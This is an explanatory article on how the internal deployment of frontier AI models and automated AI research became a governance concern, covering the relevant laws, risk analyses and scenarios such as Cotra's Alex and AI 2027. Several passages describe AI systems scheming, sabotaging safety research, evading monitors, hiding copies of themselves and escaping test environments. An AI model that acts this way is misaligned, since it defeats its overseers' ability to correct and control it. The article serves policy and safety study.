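# How internal deployment and automated AI research became a concern of frontier AI governance, 2024 to 2026

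## What internal deployment means and why it became a question for law

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use those models themselves, usually before anyone outside can. Their staff use them to write software, run experiments and, increasingly, build the next model. This is usually called internal deployment. External deployment means giving customers access through a product or a programming interface.

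Months can pass between a model's internal deployment and its public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*.

AI research is the internal use of AI that draws the most concern. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic figures in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. No company has yet achieved fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones.

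Most of the early writing on the dangers of internal deployment came from AI safety researchers. Then, between July and December 2025, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and two American state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, addressed it. Several bills in Congress would add federal duties, but none had become law by November 2026, when the lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed the field in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

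### Two definitions and a sample model

Stix and most of her co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Their paper defines internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", and later work has largely shared this definition. A system includes the model's trained parameters, or weights, and what surrounds them, such as standing instructions and databases that the model can search.

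Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". They consider a model internally deployed when its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which "materially shape the developer's AI research, development, or operational infrastructure". These tasks include conducting AI research and safety research, making training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure.

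Suppose a company with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California and New York laws, these figures make the model a "frontier model" and the company a "large frontier developer". For four months, only the company's staff use the model, for AI research, and then the company releases it.

During the four months, both definitions cover the sample model. On the day of release, Apollo's definition stops applying, but the privileged-tasks definition still applies if the company's researchers keep using the model with the same access to the training code. If staff had used the model only to draft press releases during the four months, only Apollo's definition would have covered that use. The newer privileged-tasks definition therefore covers fewer kinds of task but more models.

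Charnock and colleagues argue that most concerns depend on how much autonomy a model has inside the company and which controls apply, and hardly at all on whether the public can also use it. They would keep a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that nobody outside can use, because outsiders have particular trouble judging what such a model could do if stolen. SB 53 gives their view some legal support. It covers risk from a developer's "internal use of its frontier models", a phrase that does not on its face exclude a model already on sale. Still, Apollo's sense remains the common one, and it is what "internal deployment" means when used without further comment.

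### The same model, inside and outside

The model that staff use may behave quite differently from the later product, even if the two share the same weights. Before a release, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and add content filters. Researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, as Kwon and Casper (2026) describe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Stix and colleagues argue that developers have less incentive to add safeguards for internal use, because safeguards often reduce capability somewhat and matter less to a developer's reputation when the only users are employees.

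They admitted that their comparison was speculative because public evidence was lacking. A little has come out since. Charnock and colleagues record that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use. That was a real check, but a short one for a model that the company then withheld from the public for months.

A model deployed internally has more permissions than one offered to customers. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, while an internal research system may read the company's codebase, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues suggest it could also alter its own weights or oversight mechanisms, or those of its successor. Some employees can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every request.

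Wider permissions let an internal model do more, from answering an employee's questions to working as a "virtual coworker" that takes on whole projects and makes the decisions along the way. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, crediting Claude with a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They conclude that internal deployment lies upstream of external deployment. How a company uses its private model this year affects which public models exist next year, and how soon.

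Outsiders can learn a good deal about a released model even without its developer's help, because users complain, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors look for flaws. Outsiders get none of this information about an internal model. It may not even have a fixed version to inspect, since staff can fine-tune it, connect it to new tools and split it into variants at any time. Kwon and Casper contrast internal models with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers file trial protocols with the regulator before testing begins.

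### Four risks

Four risks recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in who does the harm: the AI system itself, a thief or saboteur, an employee, or the people who run the company.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues describe how automating AI research could lead to it. The process starts with misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system has learned and those its developers intended. A misaligned system may scheme, pursuing its goals covertly while appearing to comply, so the developer's tests miss the problem. The developer then uses the system for AI research. It performs well, perhaps by making training much cheaper, and is given more computing power and less supervision. During this work it encounters ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective. Each time it quietly evades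 one of these obstacles and succeeds at its task, the success reinforces the evasion. Eventually it could weaken the monitoring, hide copies of itself, sabotage the safety research that might expose it and influence the model that will replace it. Copies may be running throughout the company before anyone notices.

Faster progress would make all of this harder to catch, and Stix and colleagues roughly calculate how much faster it could be. Algorithmic efficiency has lately improved about threefold a year, so a developer can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the computing. From a starting level E₀, efficiency after t years is E₀ × 3^t. If AI researchers raise the yearly gain to ninefold, it becomes E₀ × 9^t. Setting 9^t = 3 gives t = 0.5, so a year's progress at the old rate takes six months. The report loosely describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but the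 pace only doubles when the yearly factor triples. Tripling the pace would require a yearly factor of 27, and a year's progress would then take four months, which is as long as the sample model spends in-house.

This scenario is entirely hypothetical. When the Apollo report appeared, its evidence was clumsy scheming by models in controlled experiments. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, has since examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", meaning agents that run on their own without anyone knowing. This is much less serious than a system nobody can stop, but the finding is about models that companies were using.

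Theft does not require the model to misbehave. Once training ends, the weights exist as files, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that this risk is harder to undo than the others, because a company can end the risk from internal use or sale by stopping either one, but the weights stay worth stealing for as long as they exist. A saboteur would target the same infrastructure, for instance to alter training data so that a hidden backdoor passes from one generation of models to the next. By the time of the Apollo report, twenty companies had signed the commitments that followed the 2024 summit in Seoul, including a promise to protect unreleased weights.

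An employee may already have the access that a thief wants. An employee with a helpful-only model can ask for help with a cyberattack without being refused. One who controls the system prompt can also instruct the model to favour his or her interests whenever colleagues use it. Stix and colleagues mention a loosely related public case. According to press reports, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, xAI's Grok 3 for a time carried an instruction to ignore sources that linked Elon Musk or Donald Trump to misinformation. That instruction came to light in a public product, but far fewer people would be in a position to notice one in a model used only inside a company.

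Power can become concentrated without anyone breaking the company's rules. The leadership could reserve the best model for itself and a few trusted researchers. If automated research then sped up progress through better software alone, there would be no new data centres to alert outsiders. The group could end up with a workforce of AI copies and with abilities in persuasion, cyber operations and strategy beyond those of the best human experts. Coups have traditionally needed many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, but a coup by this group would need few. Stix and colleagues also describe a slower version in which governments come to depend on a company's systems without anyone setting out to seize power.

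This last risk looks the most speculative of the four because it depends on a very large lead that comes from software alone and stays secret. The secrecy, at least, seems doubtful after November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. But a company that restricted its best model to a handful of people would have fewer employees who could talk.

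### What a law misses when release is the trigger

Product safety law commonly imposes its duties at the point of sale, because the main danger is to the buyer. METR's examples are crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. If the law treated the sample model the same way, it would require a safety test just before release. By then the model would have spent four months among the company's training code, and if it schemes, it could already have influenced its successor. If someone stole the weights in the second month, a test in the fourth could not recover them. Any misuse by an employee during those months would already have happened, and the leadership would already have had its private lead. METR still considers pre-release testing probably necessary, because it can prevent harm by outside users, but it objects to treating a model as safe until then.

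Requiring tests only before release might also encourage companies to keep models in-house to avoid them. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a release without also delaying development and internal deployment. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to the summary of an Axios report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) calls for safeguards that reach risky uses "behind closed doors".

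An earlier trigger is hard to place because a model that helps with research is in use while it is still being developed, often with no single day on which "use" begins. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes creating a definite date by having the developer file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after the filing, ten at first and perhaps ninety later, staff could use the model only for safety testing.

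The California and New York laws define "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party. Use by staff is therefore not deployment, so both statutes have to name internal use separately and attach separate duties to it. Before either state enacted its law, however, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

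The EU AI Act relies on two other terms. A provider "places on the market" a model or system by supplying it in the Union for the first time. It "puts into service" a system by supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the first term. The second, which seems to fit the sample model's four months better, applies to AI systems. Kwon and Casper point to a recital, one of the explanatory clauses before the Act's articles, under which a model should count as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also holds that models that never reach the public may fall under the Act. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

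### Main steps, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 after six months of availability in-house.
- May 2024: AI companies at the Seoul summit promise to protect unreleased model weights.
- January 2025: METR publishes its case against relying on pre-release testing alone.
- April 2025: Apollo Research publishes *AI Behind Closed Doors*.
- July 2025: The EU's code of practice appears, three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect.
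- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, with provisions on internal use that Kwon and Casper call nearly identical to California's.
- May 2026: METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents in use inside four companies.
- July 2026: OpenAI models under test escape their environment and break into the AI platform Hugging Face.
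- November 2026: Axios reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear unreleased models are too unsafe to release.
- December 2026: The last month before the RAISE Act takes effect, on 1 January 2027.

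## The concern among safety researchers before 2024

The worry about AI that builds better AI is much older than today's frontier AI companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a technological singularity to this paper.

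Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### The step that critics doubted

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has two premises: people can build an ultraintelligent machine, and designing machines is intellectual work. Hardly anyone disputes the second. But together they show only that the first such machine can be followed by a better one, not how much better it would be or how soon it would arrive.

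Good's premises are consistent both with improvement that grows without limit and with improvement that levels off. If each generation of machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the machines are almost eleven times as good as the first after 25 generations. But if improvements get harder to find and the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine still designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

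Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, addressed this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent a system becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He drew some of his evidence from human evolution, where modest changes to the brain seem to have brought large gains in ability. He had to allow for a selection effect, since only a species that had made such gains would be able to study them. He thought an intelligence explosion was likely, but titled his last chapter "An Open Problem".

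The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question a compact form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He set the rate at which a system's intelligence I improves equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by how strongly the problem resists:

dI/dt = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system. Once the system does most of the research on itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is steady, and if it falls, growth is faster than exponential. The dispute was over how recalcitrance would change, which nobody had measured.

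Critics also doubted that the explosion would happen in one place. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, expected improvements to come from many firms trading with and learning from one another, so no single project would get far ahead. If Hanson is right, a company's internal model is only slightly ahead of what others have, which reduces the danger of a small group with a secret lead, though the company can still lose control of the model.

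The concern about automated AI research can be justified without Good's full conclusion of an intelligence explosion. It requires only that AI systems speed up research appreciably. But this weaker claim is also open to the doubt about returns, because the faster pace that Stix and colleagues calculated assumes an answer to the question Yudkowsky had left open.

### Magma and Alex

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly reasoned about intelligent machines in general. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research, described one hypothetical company in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). The company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do anything a scientist can do at a computer.

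Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people. Then it practises on a huge range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to business advice, and human evaluators reward the results they like. Cotra chose these training methods because developers already used all of them. Magma keeps Alex off the internet during training. Afterwards, it connects hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of copies of Alex and puts them to work on Magma's own research, including chip design and better software for training AI.

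Cotra calls this stage "deployment", though nothing in the story depends on selling Alex to anyone. It is internal deployment with very wide permissions.

She argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that the training recipe keeps working until models can advance science on their own. The third is that companies work hard on everyday faults, such as prejudiced or dishonest answers, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She found the second assumption plausible. She adopted the other two without believing them, to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover.

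Cotra argued that a model trained to be honest could still learn to deceive. Evaluators make mistakes, and an answer that matches a mistake earns more reward than a true one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex, her hypothetical model, in the 1400s, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have earned more reward by keeping quiet. A model that understands how people train it can learn to spot such cases. Cotra expected Alex to understand its position about as well as a junior lawyer who realises that drinks after work affect who makes partner. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever looks best to its evaluators, which she called "playing the training game".

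Magma, the hypothetical AI company in Cotra's scenario, could hire more thoughtful evaluators, punish the lies it catches and set traps. She thought these measures would work well on ordinary misbehaviour. But she argued that they would also change what a model has to do to look good, and that a capable model would adjust. Even if Magma removed every case in which deception was rewarded, an honest model would only score as well as one that did whatever earned the most reward.

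While Alex is confined, this does limited harm. Students and employees often flatter the people who grade them. The danger grows once the copies start doing research. They make hardware more efficient, so Magma can run more copies on the same budget, and they earn money that buys more hardware. They also find ways to improve their own thinking. Soon the staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward broad results such as rising profits. Alex can then get more by seizing control of its rewards than by pleasing the staff. If Magma catches a clumsy attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait for a better chance.

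In Cotra's scenario, Alex would pass every behavioural test Magma could devise, even one run before staff used the model. METR later objected to the timing of safety tests, but changing the timing would not help in this scenario.

In 2022, Cotra's story had almost no support from real models. She noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had little grasp of its own situation and could not consistently predict even text describing how it worked. Some people she spoke to argued that honesty is a simpler strategy than manipulation, so training would tend to find it first. She replied that it seemed dangerous to count on training being powerful enough to produce a model like Alex yet weak in exactly the most convenient way. Her reply is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that training would favor the deceptive strategy. At least a few machine-learning researchers considered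 her scenario more likely than she did, but thought the danger was much smaller.

She also thought the exact story was very unlikely. She considered the most probable future to be one with slower progress and more specialised models, which companies would train continuously for years, with "no real line" between using the current model and training the next one. In 2026, Kwon and Casper also had difficulty separating use from training.

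### Internal use as a safety strategy

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, took up her scenario at a point where the company, Magma, still has a choice. He supposes that Magma could build something like Alex within a year, and would then have between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. He asks what Magma should do with that time.

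If Magma builds and uses the system, Magma may cause the catastrophe itself, which Karnofsky calls "action risk". If it holds back, a less careful company may build one instead, which he calls "inaction risk". Karnofsky (2022) described the same dilemma for general readers that December in *Racing through a minefield*. Most of the action risk remains if Magma keeps the model from customers but lets its own researchers use it. Karnofsky thought free access to the internet might be enough for a misaligned system to exploit security holes, copy itself and recruit human helpers.

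His proposal relied on using AI inside the company. A model that was safe enough could find security flaws before hostile systems did, or help governments detect dangerous projects. Above all, it could speed up alignment research. Magma could use the results to build a more powerful model that was still safe, use that model for further alignment research, and share the methods with its rivals.

The plan is circular because Magma would be relying on safety research done by a system that might itself be unsafe. Karnofsky proposed several ways to reduce this circularity. Magma could use deliberately limited models, such as ones that do not plan many steps ahead. It could have different models check each other's work for deception, or examine a model's internal workings directly. It could also insist on research that people can understand. For example, if Magma asked for a better solar panel,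 Karnofsky would prefer that the model explain the engineering so that people could design the panel themselves, rather than provide factory instructions that work for reasons nobody understands. He knew of no method that would clearly and robustly produce honesty or the other properties he wanted, and he judged the risk "serious but not inevitable".

Elsewhere in the same series he added a fictional outside body to monitor the leading AI projects, with a name modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be a private charity working with the companies' permission or a regulator with legal authority. He also wanted Magma to guard its model weights closely. Both measures could apply whether or not a product had been released to the public.

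OpenAI turned the central part of this strategy into a company programme in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a "Superalignment" team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI planned to run it at large scale to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems.

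OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard to judge unaided. It would then search the resulting models for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in their internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

The case for the plan is that human researchers are scarce, while a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. People can also often recognise good research that they could not have produced. Cotra's argument counts against the second reason, because a model that has learned to please its evaluators would also write alignment research that pleases them, and its errors may be hard to spot. Testing the methods on deliberately misaligned models is a sensible check, but it shows only that the methods catch the kinds of misalignment researchers know how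 to create.

The skills needed for alignment research also overlap heavily with those needed to make models more capable, so a company that builds an automated alignment researcher has probably also built most of an automated AI researcher. Developers could now defend internal deployment as a way to reduce risk, and a blanket restriction on it would also restrict some safety work. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, but the aim of automating research remained.

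### What experts thought in May 2023

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British think tank, had asked experts about internal deployment. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of their survey. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May. Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

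One statement was that these companies should treat internal deployments, "e.g. using models for writing code", similarly to external ones, and in particular that they should assess the risks first. Of the 36 people who answered this optional question, 77.8 per cent agreed, ten of them strongly and eighteen somewhat. Three disagreed, four were neutral and one did not know. The statement's average score of 0.97 ranked it 45th out of 50.

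| What companies should do | Answers | Agree | Strongly agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying powerful models | 51 | 98.0% | 92.2% | 1.90 |
| Protect against espionage | 38 | 97.4% | 71.1% | 1.63 |
| Contain models with dangerous capabilities | 51 | 80.4% | 52.9% | 1.33 |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 36 | 77.8% | 27.8% | 0.97 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 72.5% | 25.5% | 0.90 |

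Nearly all respondents strongly favoured assessing risks before deployment, but only about a quarter of those who answered strongly favoured extending that to a company's own use. They were much more worried about theft. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons. Some respondents may have doubted the danger, and others may have objected to the word "similarly", since it could mean putting every in-house coding tool through the checks meant for a public product.

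Respondents agreed on average with all 50 statements, including this low-ranked one, whose score near 1 still meant "somewhat agree". Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement throughout. The statements did not specify how or when companies should carry out each practice, so someone could endorse this one while thinking of a much more capable model some years away.

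The sample has larger problems. The researchers chose whom to invite and acknowledged a likely bias towards people they already knew. People with stronger views may also have been more likely to reply. The list leaned heavily towards specialists in AGI safety and governance. It included few safety engineers or people from aviation and nuclear power, who might have questioned why a system should be exempt from assessment because only staff use it. Around half of the respondents worked at AI companies. Karnofsky was among those who agreed to be named, so the survey partly polled the people who had developed the argument.

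Respondents from civil society supported the internal-deployment statement least, averaging 0.50, compared with 1.10 for those from the companies and 1.17 for academics. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences between sectors on any single statement.

Respondents could also propose practices that were not on the list. Only one respondent suggested that companies track and report how well their models can automate AI research and development.

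Schuett and colleagues hoped their findings would contribute to a process in which companies try out practices, the best ones become standards, and legislators write those standards into law. The survey shows that the idea of assessing internal deployments was circulating two years before any of the laws covered here, though it does not show that any legislator took the idea from the survey.

### The first papers on regulation and the first company frameworks

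*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, proposed testing the most capable models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them. The results would guide decisions about training as well as deployment, so testing would have to begin well before release. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities included AI development. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, called for safety standards for these models, reporting that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and enforcement, possibly through licences.

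Neither paper settled how good at AI research a model would have to be before its developer should change how it used the model internally. A company could therefore test a model, find that it was a capable researcher, and have no agreed rule about whether to let it work on the next training run.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was a safety framework (a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks). It sorted models into safety levels and required stronger protections as capabilities rose. It covered internal use in two places. It counted misuse by malicious or compromised staff among the risks of deployment, and it recognised dangers from merely possessing a powerful model, such as theft of the model or its escape on its own during internal use. The rules on the dangers of possession governed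 whether Anthropic could continue training, so they applied whether or not it released the model.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. In one area, autonomy, a model could be rated "high" if it could do open-ended machine-learning work that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI would not deploy a model that still rated "high" in any area after safeguards, but it could continue to develop one. The framework used "deployment" to mean release for external impact, so OpenAI could still use a model internally for AI research even if its skill at that research barred its release. OpenAI promised tighter security for such models, but security addresses theft better than it addresses what a model does for its authorised users.

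Both frameworks were voluntary, and each company could rewrite its own. Neither required the company to tell a government that staff had begun using a new model, or what they were using it for.

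## Scenarios and forecasts of automated researchers inside AI companies, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays on where AI was heading. It gave a detailed timetable and estimated how many chips and automated researchers there would be, whereas Good had said only that his ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner thought AI systems could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027 and become vastly superhuman about a year later. He also had a financial interest in AI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

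### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner's chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* starts from the computing power he expected by 2027, which was tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100. Each would cost about $1 an hour to run. At the price OpenAI then charged for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. With 30 million chips, the sum is:

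30 million × $1 per hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens per hour

He guessed that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate, a trillion tokens an hour would equal nearly 200 million people thinking around the clock. Reserving half the chips for experiments would leave the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company.

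A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which Aschenbrenner estimated would give it a million researchers working at 100 times human speed. He seems to have counted some labour twice, because he treats the 100 million as already working at five times human speed. Correcting for that gives a figure closer to 160,000. But he offered the numbers only to show plausibility, and his conclusion would hold even if they contained much larger errors.

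Aschenbrenner concluded that automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Ten years at that rate would produce a 100,000-fold gain, which he compared to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argued that this tenfold speed-up could come from about a million times more research effort. If the speed-up is spread evenly, each tenfold increase in effort has to quicken progress by only about 47 per cent.

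Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a million times more researchers would not bring a million times more chips. Aschenbrenner considered this the most important bottleneck, but argued that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of each chip by catching bugs before an experiment starts, testing ideas on small models and predicting which experiments are worth running. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

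James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, put the objection another way, asking why the tens of thousands of researchers in universities contribute so little to the leading models if more researchers speed up progress so much. Bradbury answered that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner responded that many academics work on the wrong problems and cannot see the companies' unpublished methods. Both explanations are plausible, but they are hard to separate because academics lack both the chips and the inside knowledge.

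He thought the other obstacles would only cause delays. Because the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, he sketched a slower path in which work speeds up by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least three times a year later, and ten times or more in 2028 or 2029. He accepted that algorithms must have some physical limit but doubted that it lay within the next five orders of magnitude of improvement. Kannegieter (2024) objected in the online magazine Lawfare that the forecast of imminent AGI, on which all of this depends, rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

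### OpenBrain's private models

Ten months later, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) presented the same idea as a forecast in story form, told almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its models to build the next.

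The forecasters gave each model a "progress multiplier". If OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in three weeks without it, the multiplier is 3. It covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish. It excludes growth in computing power, which the forecasters credited with about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

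| Time in the story | Best internal model | Multiplier | Best OpenBrain model on sale | What governments know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 | OpenBrain has assured Washington that Agent-1 refuses malicious requests |
| January to February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 | A few dozen US officials know its full abilities |
| March to June 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 10 | Agent-1 | The President sees an early version; Britain knows nothing |
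| July to August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 by August | Agent-3-mini | The White House plans for a rogue AI; close allies get limited access |
| September to October 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini | Officials join a committee overseeing OpenBrain after a leak |

In *AI 2027*, the gap between private and public models opens with Agent-2. OpenBrain, the AI company in the scenario, decides not to release the model after its safety team finds that it might be able to copy itself and survive if it escaped. OpenBrain also wants to use Agent-2 for its own research. A footnote lists those who know what the model can do as 200 OpenBrain researchers and executives, 50 government officials (five of them from the US AI Safety Institute), and Chinese spies. In February 2027 OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, whose main interest is in hacking. China steals the model's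 weights soon afterwards.

OpenBrain then builds Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together produce as much as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. In July it sells a cheaper, weaker version, Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators get this version a week before release and find that, with some retraining, it could guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon. By then OpenBrain has used the full Agent-3 internally for four months, the same length of time as with the sample model.

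Britain learns nothing of this because OpenBrain, which had promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before "deployment", defined the term as external deployment only. The European Union is just as far behind, since OpenBrain has not released its best models there. The scenario shows that a duty tied to release misses models used only inside the company, and a busy official could absorb it more easily than a legal analysis.

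In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any person. It has learned to care about succeeding at its tasks and advancing AI, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as obstacles. It quietly does worse work on the safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-3, which monitors it, notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety tasks, as though the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, but China is two months behind and the evidence is circumstantial.

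Congress and the public find out in October 2027, when someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds with a joint committee of officials and executives, and the worried researchers ask it to halt all internal use of Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and its AIs eventually kill nearly everyone, while in the other the company slows down and people stay in control.

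Kokotajlo and his co-authors said their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold five times faster or slower. They meant neither ending as a recommendation. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland stressed that any single detail was unlikely. He recalled giving the specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

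### Returns to research, and who controls the researchers

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examined the feedback loop without tying it to a date. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. That month their colleagues Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, on whether AI progress could keep accelerating even without more chips. *AI 2027* links to it where OpenBrain hopes to start an intelligence explosion.

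Eth and Davidson's answer depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that software twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times better, and the next doubling of effort takes half as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 40 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows and the explosion dies out. This is Bostrom's question about recalcitrance in a form that people can try to measure.

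Eth and Davidson found that the evidence, though thin, suggested that r could well be above 1. Aschenbrenner had reached a similar view by rough arithmetic. Algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years, while a leading company's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold. Since 100 is 10 squared, r would be about 2.

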